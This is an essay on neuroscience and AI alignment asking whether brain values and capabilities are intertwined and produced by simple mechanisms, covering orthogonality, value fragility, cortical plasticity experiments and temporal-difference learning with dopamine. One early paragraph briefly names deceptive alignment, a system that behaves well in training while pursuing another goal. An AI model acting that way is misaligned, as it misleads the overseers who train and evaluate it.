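# Values and capabilities in the brain: are they intertwined, and do simple general mechanisms produce values?

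## What is claimed about values in the brain?

People and animals get both their values and their capabilities from their brains. Values are what a person or an animal lastingly cares about, such as food, friends or fairness. Capabilities are what a brain can perceive, know, predict, plan and do, regardless of what it wants. Neuroscientists have long studied how the two are related in animals and in patients with brain injuries. People who think about artificial intelligence (AI) have taken up the question too, because humans are highly capable and often care about one another. *Computational anatomy of human values* (2023), which offers an openly speculative theory of how the brain forms values, treats humans as an existence proof that general intelligence and some degree of moral behaviour can go together.

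*What's the Relationship Between "Human Values" and the Brain's Reward System?*, an online discussion, includes several readings of "human values". A person's values might be everything they want, what they would name when asked about their deepest values, perhaps after long reflection, or whatever states of the world their actions tend to bring about. One contributor tested the last reading with the example of two brothers who both want to give up smoking. One quits, while the other keeps trying and failing for the rest of his life. Judged by their actions, the brothers have opposite values about smoking, even though they would endorse the same ones. "What a person lastingly cares about" is closest to the reflective reading, but a rat cannot be asked to reflect, so animal experiments mostly measure plain wanting.

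The claim comes from a 2024 comment on *Four visions of Transformative AI success*, an essay by Steven Byrnes about the futures that people in AI safety have in mind. Byrnes works on the safety of brain-like AI. To explain their unusual lack of alarm about AI, the commenter wrote that neuroscientists are coming to the conclusion that "values and capabilities are fairly intertwined" and that "the value generators are about as simple and general as we could have gotten". A value generator is any mechanism that produces values, whether an innate drive such as hunger or a learning process that builds on such drives.

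This reader took the two findings as reasons to worry less about several problems in AI, including deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves well during training but has some other goal. The comment doesn't explain why, but the reasoning presumably has two parts. If a few general mechanisms can turn an infant into someone who cares about fairness, an engineer has to reproduce only those mechanisms, without listing everything people care about. And if values form alongside skills, a machine is less likely to become clever enough to deceive before it has acquired decent values. Another reader asked whether the generator was something like empowerment (a measure of how much an agent's actions can influence its own future situation), quoting Jacob Cannell, who calls the brain a universal learning machine.

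In Byrnes's essay, the brain learns by reward within a lifetime, but what counts as rewarding depends on innate drives related to friendship, compassion, envy, boredom and much else. His main research project is to find out what those drives are, which suggests that he doesn't expect the answer to be simple.

### The two theses on the other side

The 2024 commenter named and rejected the idea that value is complex and fragile. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, defended it in *Value is Fragile* (29 January 2009). He argued that the future will contain almost nothing worth having unless the goals that shape it inherit human morality reliably and in detail.

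*Complexity of value*, a short reference entry on the Alignment Forum, defines complexity and fragility as separate theses. Complexity means that human values have high Kolmogorov complexity, so even the shortest computer program that could print a full description of them would be long. (A list of a million coin tosses almost certainly has high complexity because no program much shorter than the list can print it, whereas a very short program can print a million zeros.) The wish to survive summarises many human actions in one rule, but people also want things that do not reduce to survival. Fragility means that losing even a small part of the rules could ruin the result, much as one wrong digit in a phone number can connect you to a stranger instead of your friend. In the standard example, a mind with every human value except the dislike of repetition might fill the future with one excellent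 experience, replayed for ever. Yudkowsky did not expect such a mind to correct itself, because an efficient agent explores only until further exploring stops being worthwhile and then repeats the best thing it has found. He saw wanting novelty for its own sake as a peculiarity of how evolution built human beings.

Now, both theses are about values, the finished product, whereas the commenter's second claim is about generators. A short program can produce a long and intricate output if it also reads in a long input, and a human childhood is a very long input. Writing K for Kolmogorov complexity, and counting any randomness in development as part of experience:

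K(values) ≤ K(generators) + K(experience) + a constant

So values could be as complex as Yudkowsky thinks even if the mechanisms that generate them are very short. Simple generators would undermine the inference that someone has to write all that complexity down by hand. But values could still be fragile. A small mistake in a short generator might change the resulting values enormously or hardly at all, and we can't tell which from the generator's length.

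The other opposing idea is the orthogonality thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom sets out in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). It holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal (something wanted for its own sake). Bostrom pictures intelligence and final goals as the two axes of a graph on which each point is a possible agent. By intelligence he means only skill at prediction, planning and reasoning from means to ends, so an extremely intelligent machine might care only about counting the grains of sand on one island. He borrows another example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, of a man who cares about his future pains in the ordinary way except for those that fall on a Tuesday. Bostrom allows that the man may be irrational, but says he could still be a superb planner.

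Bostrom admits some exceptions to his thesis. A very dim system might lack the memory to hold complicated motives. A goal may have to connect with an agent's decision-making before it counts as the agent's goal, and that takes some processing power. A mind that could rewrite itself and badly wanted to be stupid would probably not stay intelligent for long. He adds in a footnote that the thesis concerns what is logically possible, and that giving a machine a chosen goal might be very hard in practice.

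Because of that footnote, no discovery about brains could refute the thesis. Even if wants and skills shared every cell in the human head, humans would just be a cluster of points on Bostrom's graph, and all the other points would stay where they were. Neuroscience can help answer the narrower question of whether one can change a creature's goals without changing its skills, if it acquired those skills the way animals do. It bears more directly on another claim in the paper. Bostrom thinks an AI with a simple goal, such as counting sand, would be easier to build than one with human-like values. If human values grow out of a few simple mechanisms that a machine could run, the difference in difficulty is smaller than he supposes.

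### A hungry rat at a lever

Researchers describe most of the evidence on the brain in terms of reinforcement learning, the study of how an agent learns from reward. An example of such an agent is a hungry rat in a box with a lever that releases a food pellet.

When a hungry rat presses a lever by accident and gets a food pellet, eating it triggers a reward, a signal that needs no prior learning, marks an outcome as good or bad, and changes later behaviour. The reward function is the rule that turns events and bodily states into reward. It depends on hunger, so the same pellet gives a full rat little or no reward. In people, according to *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, the reward function makes pain bad and eating when hungry good, and it covers "dozens of other things".

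After a few accidents the rat begins to expect something from the lever. This expectation is a value estimate, a learned prediction of how much future reward a situation or action will bring. (Researchers in the field usually just say "value", which invites confusion, since a rat's estimate of a lever is a long way from a person's devotion to fairness.) In the simplest version, the rat updates its estimate V after each press by

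V ← V + α(r − V)

where r is the reward it received and α, the learning rate, is a number between 0 and 1. The part in brackets is the reward prediction error, the amount by which the outcome beat or fell short of the prediction. Say a pellet is worth 1, α is 0.2, and V starts at 0. The first pellet is a complete surprise, with an error of 1, and V rises to 0.2. The second takes it to 0.36 and the third to 0.49. After twenty pellets V is about 0.99 and the error has almost vanished, because the rat now gets what it expects. If the dispenser then runs empty, the next press yields an error of about −0.99 and the estimate starts to fall.

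The usual form of the rule replaces r with r + γV′, where V′ is the value estimate of the situation the rat has just reached and γ, at most 1, discounts future reward. The rat can then learn from reaching a situation it values, before any food arrives. For example, it can learn to run towards the corner where the lever is, even though reaching the corner has never itself produced food.

The rat's policy is its learned tendency to take particular actions in particular situations, such as pressing the lever when it sees it. Its internal model of the world is what it knows about how things work, including that this lever gives pellets and that the spout on the far wall gives water. Once full, a rat that relied on policy alone would keep pressing for a while, until the poor rewards weakened the habit. A rat that used its model could work out that pressing leads to a pellet no longer worth having,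 and stop at once. If it were thirsty, it could go to the spout.

The second rat is close to the design that *Orthogonality is expensive* (2023) describes as fully factored, in which the world model, planner and reward function are separate parts and any of them can be swapped without changing the others. Bostrom's two axes fit such a machine well. But many artificial systems that learn from reward learn a policy or a value estimate directly, without a planner. *Orthogonality is expensive* points out that a policy learned under one reward function may be useless under another, because the skills and the goal were learned together. So "intertwined" has one clear technical meaning outside biology, and a learning agent's values and capabilities can be intertwined, separate or a mixture of the two, depending on its design.

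The rat also shows the difference between innate and learned values. Its liking for food when hungry is innate, but it learned to care about this lever and will stop caring if the pellets stop for good. Human values are harder to sort. Someone who took up the piano for a parent's praise may still play decades later, when no one is listening. A contributor to the discussion of human values and reward argued that even people with identical reward circuitry would end up with very different values, because different strategies would have been rewarded over their lives. The contributor also claimed that reward circuitry varies much less from person to person than values do, which is plausible, but gave no measurements of either.

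A few parts of the brain matter most here. The cortex is the folded outer sheet of the brain, and it holds much of what the rat has learned about levers, pellets and the layout of the box. The striatum, a mass of cells beneath the cortex, helps to select actions and learns which ones have led to reward. The hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain, monitors the state of the body and helps to produce hunger, thirst and other drives. The brainstem joins the brain to the spinal cord and controls breathing, heartbeat and many inborn reactions, such as those to taste. Dopamine neurons, most of which sit at the top of the brainstem, release the chemical dopamine into the striatum and parts of the cortex. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* recounts that the responses of some of these neurons closely parallel the reward prediction error. This parallel is the main reason that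 neuroscientists and AI researchers can discuss reward with each other.

Some writers sort these parts into two groups. The learning subsystem (chiefly the cortex, striatum, hippocampus and cerebellum) learns its content during life. The steering subsystem (chiefly the hypothalamus and brainstem) is mostly specified by genes and supplies drives and reward. This division is a theory, and its boundaries are fairly contentious.

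### What "intertwined" could mean

The 2024 comment does not define the word, and at least three different findings would fit it.

One way values and capabilities might be intertwined is by sharing tissue. The same neurons, or the same patch of cortex, might encode both how much a rat wants a food pellet and where the lever is. Experimenters can check by recording from the cells and looking for any that track only the pellet's value.

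Another claim is that wanting and knowledge each fail without the other. Everyone accepts a weak version of this, since a rat that wants pellets but can't find the lever goes hungry. The stronger version, which is worth testing, is that damage to either always damages the other. A rat that lost all interest in food but still knew its way around the box would count against this, as would a person who lost their memory but kept their affections.

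The remaining possibility is shared learning, in which a single process builds both values and capabilities. The prediction error in the rat example could do this, because it corrects the estimate of what the lever is worth and can also strengthen whatever movement the rat has just made.

One of these can easily hold without another. Engineers often build agents in which one prediction error trains two separate stores, a value estimate in one and a policy in the other, so the two share learning but not tissue. After training, the engineer can delete the value estimate and the agent will still press the lever, so the policy does not lastingly depend on the estimate either. Conversely, a hard disk keeps a family's accounts and photographs in the same material, but wiping the accounts leaves the photographs intact. A rat may need both its hypothalamus and its cortex to feed itself in the box,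 although the two are different tissue with different origins.

The three are not equally useful to the commenter. Shared tissue in a rat implies very little about a machine with a different layout. Mutual dependence would matter more, because it affects whether anyone could replace a capable system's goals without losing its abilities. The hope that a system will learn good values along with skills depends mainly on shared learning, and even then the reward function has to reward something good.

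### What "simple" could mean

The word "simple" also needs clarifying. It could describe the learning rule. The rule for the rat fits on one line, and it is general too, since it works as well for water or warmth as for food. But it would work equally well for a rat whose reward function made pain good and food bad. The rule explains how an animal comes to pursue what rewards it, but doesn't determine what those rewards are.

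"Simple" could also describe the list of innate drives. A list of a few dozen drives is short compared with everything people have ever cared about, but long compared with a single principle such as empowerment. Byrnes and the commenter could therefore agree on the number of drives and still disagree about whether to call the list simple.

Lastly, "simple" could describe the genetic instructions that build the generators, and even a short list of drives may need long instructions. To make eating rewarding when the rat is hungry, the genes have to build a gauge of the body's energy stores, a detector for food in the mouth, and a connection between them. To make the company of friends rewarding, they have to build something that responds to a friend in an animal that has not yet learned what a friend looks or sounds like. That one drive might need more instructions than ten bodily appetites,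 each with its own sensor. Genes can also reuse a plan, so a long list of similar drives can need few instructions. A researcher who finds that dopamine neurons broadcast one simple error signal knows something about the learning rule, but still has to study the hypothalamus and brainstem to count the drives and see how much wiring each one takes.

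## Is the cortex a universal learning machine?

Jacob Cannell makes the boldest argument for a simple, general learning rule. In an online essay, *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* (2015), he proposes that people learn all of their significant mental algorithms, meaning the procedures the brain runs to get things done. His later examples were adding numbers, forming sentences, walking upright and courtship.

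Cannell does think some things are innate. In his account, genes build the machinery for learning and reward, which he calls "somewhat complicated". They also specify a rough initial architecture (which parts the brain has and roughly how they connect) and a small library of simple circuits, which he compares to a computer's operating system. Almost everything else comes from experience. He says 99.999% of the information in an adult mind comes from culture, but he doesn't show how he got the number.

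"Universal" is a term from computer science, where a universal machine can run any program if it has enough time and memory. Cannell's machine also writes its own programs, by learning. Finding something that people can't learn in practice doesn't refute his claim, just as an old PC is still a general computer even if some calculations would take it centuries.

Cannell sets his view against evolved modularity, which the evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby popularized. They picture the mind as a "crowded zoo" of programs, each evolved to solve one ancestral problem, such as choosing a mate, finding food or watching for predators. As Cannell describes it, learning in most of these modules only adjusts an existing program and supplies it with data.

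Both sides accept some innate structure and some learning, but they disagree about how much of each there is. Cannell told one reader that the brain is "certainly not a pure" universal learner. His thesis is also easier to defend than it looks because of the word "significant", which he said covers almost everything that infants can't do at birth. But an ability that appears late isn't necessarily learned, just as boys grow beards at puberty without being taught.

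### One circuit in many places

Cannell traces the idea to the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle, who found that the cortex has a simple, uniform architecture. It is a sheet of neurons five or six layers deep, with much the same pattern of connections repeated across it. If the areas for sight, hearing and touch share a circuit, they may differ mainly in the input they receive.

Even opponents accept much of this. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador believes that genes specify most animal behaviour, but in *A critique of pure learning* (2019) he accepts that visual and auditory cortex have quite similar wiring, though each has some peculiarities. Cannell, for his part, notes that some motor areas have unusually large output cells.

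But uniform anatomy is weak evidence for learning. A memory chip looks the same under a microscope whether the factory or the owner wrote the data on it. Experimenters had to change the cortex's input to find out where its contents come from.

### Ferrets that saw with auditory cortex

The most famous attempt used newborn ferrets. Signals from the eye normally travel to a visual relay in the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain, and from there to the visual cortex. *Cortical GABAergic Interneurons in Cross-Modal Plasticity following Early Blindness* describes the surgery, which Mriganka Sur pioneered in ferrets. Surgeons damaged the part of the midbrain that normally receives other fibres from the eye, and cut the fibres that carry sound to the auditory relay. Fibres from the eye then grew into the auditory relay, which had lost its usual input but still sent its output to the auditory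 cortex.

The surgeons had not touched the cortex itself, but when the ferrets grew up, cells in their auditory cortex responded to light. Patches of these cells responded most strongly to lines at particular angles, as patches of visual cortex do, and the sideways connections between cells had also come to resemble those in visual cortex.

Von Melchner, Pallas and Sur (2000) then tested whether the ferrets could see with this cortex. They rewired one side of the brain and trained the ferrets to respond differently to lights and sounds. When signals from a light reached the rewired side, the ferrets responded to them as light rather than sound, and they still did so after the experimenters destroyed the normal visual relay there. When the experimenters destroyed the rewired auditory cortex, the ferrets' response to light on that side fell sharply, but they still responded to sound.

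Cannell regards this result, together with evidence from blind people, as decisive against evolved modularity in the cortex. The result does rule out the idea that auditory cortex can only process sound. But Makin and Krakauer (2023) point out in *Against cortical reorganisation* that the ferrets only had to detect a light and tell it from a sound, so the experiment didn't test whether they used the cells that prefer particular angles. The original experimenters cautiously suggested that the primary sensory areas perform similar operations on whatever input arrives.

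This circuit is somewhat general-purpose, though perhaps only among the senses. Makin and Krakauer say it is an open question whether prefrontal cortex, which has a different layout, would have done the same. A reader of Cannell's essay had raised a similar doubt, asking whether anyone had made motor cortex process sensory input. Cannell couldn't remember a specific example.

### Visual cortex without sight

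People who are blind from birth provide a less artificial test, because the areas that would have handled vision never receive visual input. Scans show activity there when blind people read Braille or listen to complex sounds. In one experiment, magnetic pulses at the back of the head doubled blind readers' errors in Braille. Cannell also cites blind people who find their way by clicking their tongues and listening to the echoes, a skill that draws heavily on "visual" cortex. *Short-Term Visual Deprivation, Tactile Acuity, and Haptic Solid Shape Discrimination* describes work by Kahn and Krubitzer, who removed the eyes of four-day-old opossums. Once the animals were adults, cells in what would have been primary visual cortex responded to touch, sound or both.

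Makin and Krakauer argue that none of this shows cortex taking on a new function. They say true reorganisation requires a new input, a new computation that the area doesn't perform in a typical brain, and evidence that both matter to behaviour. They think the usual examples fail this test because the capacity was already present and only grew stronger.

Some of their evidence is very good. One region of visual cortex responds to pictures of body parts in sighted people and to hand shapes felt with the fingers in blind people, so it seems to do the same job with a different sense. Children as old as twelve who were born with dense cataracts could see something right after surgeons removed them, and were even fooled by visual illusions. That would be hard to explain if touch or language had completely taken over their visual cortex, though some light may have reached their eyes before surgery.

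An experiment on cats that had lost their hearing soon after birth supports the same conclusion. Cooling a patch of cortex temporarily switches it off. When experimenters cooled an area that normally locates sounds, the deaf cats could hardly locate lights on the opposite side, whereas hearing cats had no trouble. Cooling the primary auditory cortex did not affect how the deaf cats located lights. Cooling a visual area abolished the ability to locate lights in both groups. So a region for locating things could help with a different sense but could not replace the visual system.

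The cortex of people who lost an arm had long been a standard example of takeover by neighbouring areas. In a later study, *Stable cortical body maps before and after arm amputation*, Schone, Maimon-Mor and colleagues (2025), including Makin, scanned three adults before and after the operation. According to a summary in *Pandora's Box*, the map of the missing hand was still in place up to five years later. The sample is small, but researchers in earlier studies mostly had to guess what the map had looked like before amputation.

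Language is harder to fit into this account. *Functional reorganization of the visual cortex in blindness* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies in which the visual cortex of people born blind responds more to meaningful words than to meaningless ones, and more to sentences with complicated grammar. Its response also varies with the difficulty of sums. Blind people with stronger responses do better on grammar tasks, and sighted people show no such activity in similar language tasks. Xiao and colleagues accept the three requirements as a fair test of strict reorganisation and don't claim that the changes in blind people meet them. But they doubt that strengthening existing inputs could produce responses this selective.

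Brain scans of infants help explain how both sides can be partly right. *Visual experience shapes functional connectivity between occipital and non-visual networks* compares infants, who had between 0 and 20 weeks of visual experience, with blind and sighted adults. The infants' secondary visual areas already had stronger links in activity with prefrontal cortex than with areas for hearing, touch or movement, and in this they resembled blind adults more than sighted ones. Makin and Krakauer would expect this, since it means blind people may not need new wiring to bring language into visual cortex. But the same starting links lead to different results depending on whether the child sees, as Cannell would expect. In primary visual cortex the infants fell between the two adult groups, so blindness itself also seems to change connectivity there.

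### The same areas in the same places

One reader of Cannell's essay objected that cortical areas do the same jobs in the same places in almost everyone. In an artificial neural network, by contrast, different units take on a given role each time the network is trained from a different random start. If the cortex were a general learner, the reader argued, its layout should vary from person to person.

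Cannell answered that most of the pattern "could just be geography". Primary visual cortex becomes visual because visual signals arrive there, and wiring length and signal delay vary by location, so each function has a best place. This is a reasonable reply, but it depends on the nerves arriving at the same place in every brain, which requires a somewhat detailed innate plan.

Biologists have proposed two hypotheses about how that plan works. Under the protomap hypothesis, chemical gradients assign positions to the cells that produce neurons, and the neurons inherit those positions. Under the protocortex hypothesis, the cortex starts as a uniform sheet and incoming fibres assign the areas later. In *Spatial transcriptomics reveals human cortical layer and area specification*, Qian, Coleman and colleagues (2025) measured gene activity in more than 18 million cells from human fetal cortex.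 Most areas shaded gradually into one another from front to back, but the types of neuron changed abruptly at the border between primary and secondary visual cortex, as early as the twentieth week of pregnancy. The border alone doesn't show whether the neurons inherited their identity or received it from incoming fibres, but in either case the fetus did not learn it from visual experience.

Other evidence shows that this kind of structure continues to develop before and soon after birth. *A Critical Look at Critical Periods*, a review of early brain plasticity, describes how molecules on cell surfaces guide incoming fibres and waves of spontaneous activity in the retina shape the connections. It concludes that cortex is very plastic but learns within a largely innate architecture. In *The cortical scene processing network emerges in infancy*, researchers scanned awake infants and found all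 three known regions that respond more strongly to scenes (views of places, as opposed to faces or objects) within the first nine months, in roughly adult positions. Even infants under five months showed this stronger response, which rules out learning by crawling around, though a few weeks of looking might still be necessary. *Metabolic organization of macaque visual cortex reflects visual field topography* reports that in macaques, maps of the visual field are well established before regions for particular categories appear.

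Much of this is compatible with Cannell's "rough architecture", although "rough" somewhat understates the innate detail. A genetically specified border between two visual areas gives the learner an initial layout, but not a genetic program for recognising chairs.

The same reader asked why, if cortex is so flexible, damage to one area can leave people permanently unable to recognise faces. Cannell replied that the damage destroys what the area had learned, and that other regions can relearn the lost skill, as happens after a stroke. Children who have strokes around the time of birth ought to recover best, because their brains have learned very little and they have a whole childhood ahead. But Makin and Krakauer report that recovery is often poor and that most of these children have lifelong disabilities. Language recovers better. After damage to the left side it can develop on the right,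 but in the matching areas, which already take some part in language in healthy people. If any part of the cortex could learn any function, recovery should be better and depend less on which areas remain.

### Competence at birth

Zador argues that most of what animals do comes from their genes, not from clever learning algorithms. He notes that a newborn horse can walk and follow its mother within hours, spiders are ready to hunt when they hatch, and a squirrel can jump between trees within months of birth. His best example is the burrows of deer mice. Closely related species dig tunnels of very different length and complexity, and pups raised by foster mothers of another species still dig the kind of burrow their biological parents dig.

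Some innate tendencies are social. *Neural selectivity for social interactions in the infant brain* describes an experiment in which newly hatched chicks spent more time by a screen that showed two hens moving towards each other than by one that showed the hens back to back. Innate preferences like this one probably depend on structures below the cortex.

That location matters because Cannell's main reply is that innate skills are mostly in the brainstem and other old parts of the brain, and that the cortex learns to control them. He says that small, short-lived animals gain less from learning and so depend more on innate circuits, and that rabbits need their cortex for movement much less than large primates do, with cats and dogs in between. His critic answered that this shows how much each species relies on its cortex, but not whether the cortex is a general learner. The critic added that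 horses are large and live a long time, so by Cannell's reasoning they should rely more on learning.

The reply defends the claim about the cortex, but it means claiming less about the brain as a whole. Zador is explaining whole animals, and a mouse's plan for a burrow would be just as innate if it turned out to be somewhere below the cortex. He and Cannell also disagree less than they seem to. Zador thinks that innate structure often provides a scaffold for learning. For example, when rat pups first explore an open space, cells in the hippocampus start to mark particular places, so the tendency to make a map is innate. But the pups still have to learn the map of each new place.

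### How much wiring fits in a genome?

The human genome has about 3 × 10⁹ letters, each carrying two bits because it can be one of four. Zador compares this amount of information with what a full list of the brain's connections would require. He assumes 10¹¹ neurons with about 1,000 synapses each, or 10¹⁴ synapses in all. Naming the target of one synapse takes log₂(10¹¹), or about 37 bits, because it takes that many yes-or-no choices to single out one neuron from 10¹¹.

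Genome: 3 × 10⁹ × 2 = 6 × 10⁹ bits

Wiring: 10¹⁴ × 37 = 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits

The list is too long for the genome by a factor of roughly 600,000. Zador puts the gap at six orders of magnitude or more, slightly above what his own figures give. By contrast, the worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and its genome could hold a full table of their connections many times over. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, repeat the calculation for the human cortex alone and get a gap of five to six orders of magnitude. They and Zador call this gap the genomic bottleneck.

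Cannell had already used the same limit to argue for a general learner. He argued that if genes can't specify the wiring, experience must supply it, and that evolution can find a short recipe for a general learner more easily than a long list of programs. But the limit only rules out a genome that lists every connection separately. Genes could instead contain rules, such as "connect to your four nearest neighbours", which specifies a grid of any size. The question is whether short rules can also specify a particular skill.

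Shuvaev and colleagues tested this with artificial networks. They trained a large network, with about 600,000 connection strengths, to recognise handwritten digits, and a much smaller "genomic" network, with about 2,000 parameters, to act as the rulebook. The small network took the labels of any two neurons in the large network and produced the strength of the connection between them. The researchers let the large network learn for a few steps, fitted the small network to the learned connections, used it to regenerate the large network's starting connections, and repeated the cycle. By the end, a large network built from the rulebook recognised 94% of digits before any training of its own, compared with 10% for guessing and about 98% for a network trained in the ordinary way. With a rulebook less than a third as large, it still recognised 79%.

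So a short recipe can encode a specific skill, and the smallness of the genome is much weaker evidence for a general learner than Cannell supposes. The digit rulebook, however, didn't help with pictures of clothes, which a network starting from it learned slightly more slowly than one starting from scratch. With colour photographs the rulebook gave a good head start, but the network then learned no faster than any other. The compression was also about 300-fold, far short of 600,000, although real genes needn't specify connections that the animal will learn anyway. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) extends the method to networks made of several modules, which performed equally well on two further tasks and had much more compressible wiring. Shuvaev and colleagues say that they didn't intend a realistic model, and none of this shows how brains develop, but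 it does show that the size of the genome can't settle the dispute.

### When did the learner evolve?

The psychologist Geoffrey Miller asked Cannell whether universal learning was supposed to have appeared with the first vertebrates, with social primates, or with the large brains of early humans. Bumblebees learn from reward with about a million neurons but presumably aren't universal learners, so Miller wanted to know where the line is. He also asked how the theory accounts for mental illness and sex differences, which hormones and genes obviously affect.

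Cannell answered that there is no line. The core plan of the vertebrate brain is at least 500 million years old, and the share of behaviour that an animal learns rises smoothly with its brain size and lifespan. Genetic differences between people belong to the hardware and the initial architecture, which he had always counted as innate. This answers Miller, but it makes the thesis harder to test. If every vertebrate is a universal learner to some degree, a newborn horse and a newborn human both fit the thesis, so testing it requires a separate prediction of how much each should learn.

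### What the learner is for

Even if Cannell is right that one general algorithm produces everything the cortex can do, human values might still be complex. He defines an untrained universal learning machine as having a learning algorithm, a prior (its starting assumptions about which programs are likely to work) and an initial utility function, which serves as the reward function. Like the rat's learning rule, the algorithm would work just as well with a bad utility function as with a good one.

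Some learning doesn't need reward. The ferrets' auditory cortex probably needed only a stream of visual signals to develop patches that respond to lines at different angles, and a brain might learn a great deal about how the world works in the same way. But that knowledge alone gives the brain no reason to use it one way rather than another. Cannell writes that the data a learner trains on is "all that matters" and gives the example of a system that learns to play Atari games, but that system learned from the score as well as the screen.

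Cannell says that most of the genome's complexity goes into the learning machinery and its reward circuitry. Infants have taste detectors and a simple set of likes and dislikes. Feedback from digestion then refines these, so some adults come to enjoy coffee and beer. He also says that an AI built along these lines would still need a solution to the problem of learning values.

A general learner depends on its reward function more than a specialised animal does. A spider whose genes wire up its hunting routine will catch flies even if nothing in its brain marks a fly as good, because the purpose is built into the wiring. An animal that could equally well learn to hunt, hide or play the piano has no such built-in purpose, so if its reward function is slightly wrong, it will become skilled at the wrong things.

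## Does one reward signal train both values and skills?

A general learner needs a way to turn rewards into skills, and the leading candidate is temporal-difference learning. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto introduced it to psychology and biology in the early 1980s, drawing on data about how animals learn to predict. Engineers now use it widely. In temporal-difference learning, one error signal can train both an agent's estimates of what things are worth and its tendencies to act.

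The method handles delays between an action and its consequences. *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) describes a rat looking for food in a maze. A wrong turn may have no bad effect until the rat reaches a dead end many steps later, and by then it is hard to tell which turn was the mistake.

### How the error works

Suppose the rat knew exactly how good each situation was. The value of a situation would be the sum of all the rewards still to come, with later rewards counting for less:

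V = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward now, r₁ is the reward one step later, and so on. When rewards depend on chance, V is the average. If the discount γ is 0.9, a pellet three steps away is worth 0.9³, or about 0.73, of a pellet now.

Everything after the first term is just γ times the value of the next situation. So if the rat's estimates are right, the value now equals the reward now plus γ times the value of what comes next. If they are wrong, the two sides can differ, and the difference is the temporal-difference error:

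δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

The rat then adds αδ to its estimate for the current situation, where α is the same learning rate as before. It can do this at every step, without waiting for the trip to end.

Suppose the hungry rat goes from the corner of its box to the lever, presses it, and gets a pellet worth 1. In this example, α is 0.2, there is no discounting, and both estimates start at 0.

| Trial | Error on going from corner to lever | Error when the pellet arrives | New estimate for the corner | New estimate for the lever |
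|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.10 | 0.49 |

On the first trial the rat learns only about the lever. On the second, the pellet is less surprising, so the error falls from 1 to 0.8. But the rat also gets an error of 0.2 when it reaches the lever, before any food arrives, so the corner starts to gain value. After many trials the estimated values of the corner and the lever are both close to 1, and both errors are close to 0. If an experimenter then puts the rat in the corner at unpredictable times, the error occurs when the rat finds itself there instead of when it gets the pellet, because the corner is now the earliest reliable sign that a pellet is coming.

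### Monkeys and fruit juice

Dopamine neurons in monkeys show the same shift. Schultz and colleagues describe a task in which a monkey got a drop of fruit juice for touching a lever when a small light came on. Early in training, most of the neurons fired a short burst just after the juice. After several days, they fired when the light came on and no longer responded to the juice.

When a trained monkey made a mistake and got no juice, the neurons' firing dropped below its resting rate at the moment the juice should have arrived, more than a second after the light. Nothing in the room had changed at that moment, so the drop must have depended on a prediction of when the juice was due. If the juice came half a second early or late, the burst returned.

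Between 55% and 80% of the dopamine neurons responded in these ways. Their responses were much alike, and a morsel of apple had the same effect as juice, so the signal looked like a single number for how much better or worse a reward was than predicted. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* notes that the close match between dopamine responses and prediction errors still impresses newcomers to the field. *Updating dopamine reward signals* describes a later, harder test in which monkeys worked through a sequence of steps, with the expected future reward peaking in the middle. The dopamine responses closely followed the predicted rise and fall.

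The match between the model and the neurons is incomplete. New objects also made the neurons fire the first few times they appeared, even without a reward. Puffs of air and drops of salt water didn't produce the same bursts, so the signal seemed to cover good events much better than bad ones. To get the timing right, the model also gives each cue a separate adjustable weight for every moment after it appears. Schultz and colleagues admitted that almost nothing was known about how a brain could keep such a record.

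### Adding an error with a laser

The recordings can't show that dopamine causes learning, since the neurons might only reflect learning that happens elsewhere. Steinberg, Keiflin and colleagues tested this in rats in *A Causal Link Between Prediction Errors, Dopamine Neurons and Learning* (2013), using a procedure called blocking. If a sound already predicts sugar water perfectly, and a light then starts to appear with the sound, rats learn little about the light, even after seeing it with the sugar water many times, because the sugar water never surprises them.

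The experimenters used optogenetics to add the missing surprise. They put a light-sensitive protein into the rats' dopamine neurons and an optical fibre above those neurons, so that a laser could make them fire. The rats spent about two weeks learning that the sound meant sugar water. For the next four days, they got the sound and light together, and a one-second train of laser pulses accompanied each delivery of sugar water. One control group got the same pulses but lacked the protein, and another had the protein but got the pulses between trials.

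A day later, the light appeared without sugar or laser. On the first of three test trials, the rats whose neurons had fired along with the sugar spent more time at the sugar port than either control group, so their learning had lasted overnight. Averaged over all three trials, the difference among the three groups narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.055).

Steinberg and colleagues also tried the reverse. They replaced the sugar with water or nothing, and used a laser to fire the neurons when the sugar was due. Rats normally stop going to the port fairly quickly without the sugar, but the stimulated rats kept going more than the controls did. Some of the difference remained the next day, when the laser was off.

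The learning is better explained by the brain treating the burst as a prediction error than by the stimulation making the sugar nicer. When the experimenters paired the stimulation with one of two equally popular flavours, the rats showed no increased liking for that flavour. The work shows that an artificial burst is enough to cause learning, but not that all ordinary learning from reward needs one.

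### One error, two students

So far the error has trained only predictions. In an actor-critic system it also trains the policy. The critic holds the value estimates. The actor holds a preference for each action in each situation, and the stronger the preference, the more often the agent takes that action. After each step the same δ updates both:

V(situation) ← V(situation) + αδ

preference(action) ← preference(action) + βδ

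β is the actor's own learning rate. Say the rat at the lever can either press or groom, and it begins with no preference, so it presses half the time. Let β be 0.5, and use the standard logistic formula to turn the difference in preference into a probability. The first press earns a pellet, δ is 1, and the preference for pressing rises to 0.5, which makes the chance of pressing again about 62%. Another press and another pellet, with δ at 0.8, take the preference to 0.9 and the chance to 71%.

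The critic is especially useful to the actor when rewards are many steps away. Once the rat has learned that levers are good, moving from the corner to the lever produces a positive prediction error, so the rat can learn to take that step without tracing the pellet back through all its earlier actions.

The actor affects the critic too. Schultz and colleagues define the value of a place in the maze as the reward the animal can expect from there if it follows its present policy. A rat that gets lost on half its trips from the corner to the lever should therefore value the corner about half as much as a competent rat would, and that value should rise as the rat's skill improves.

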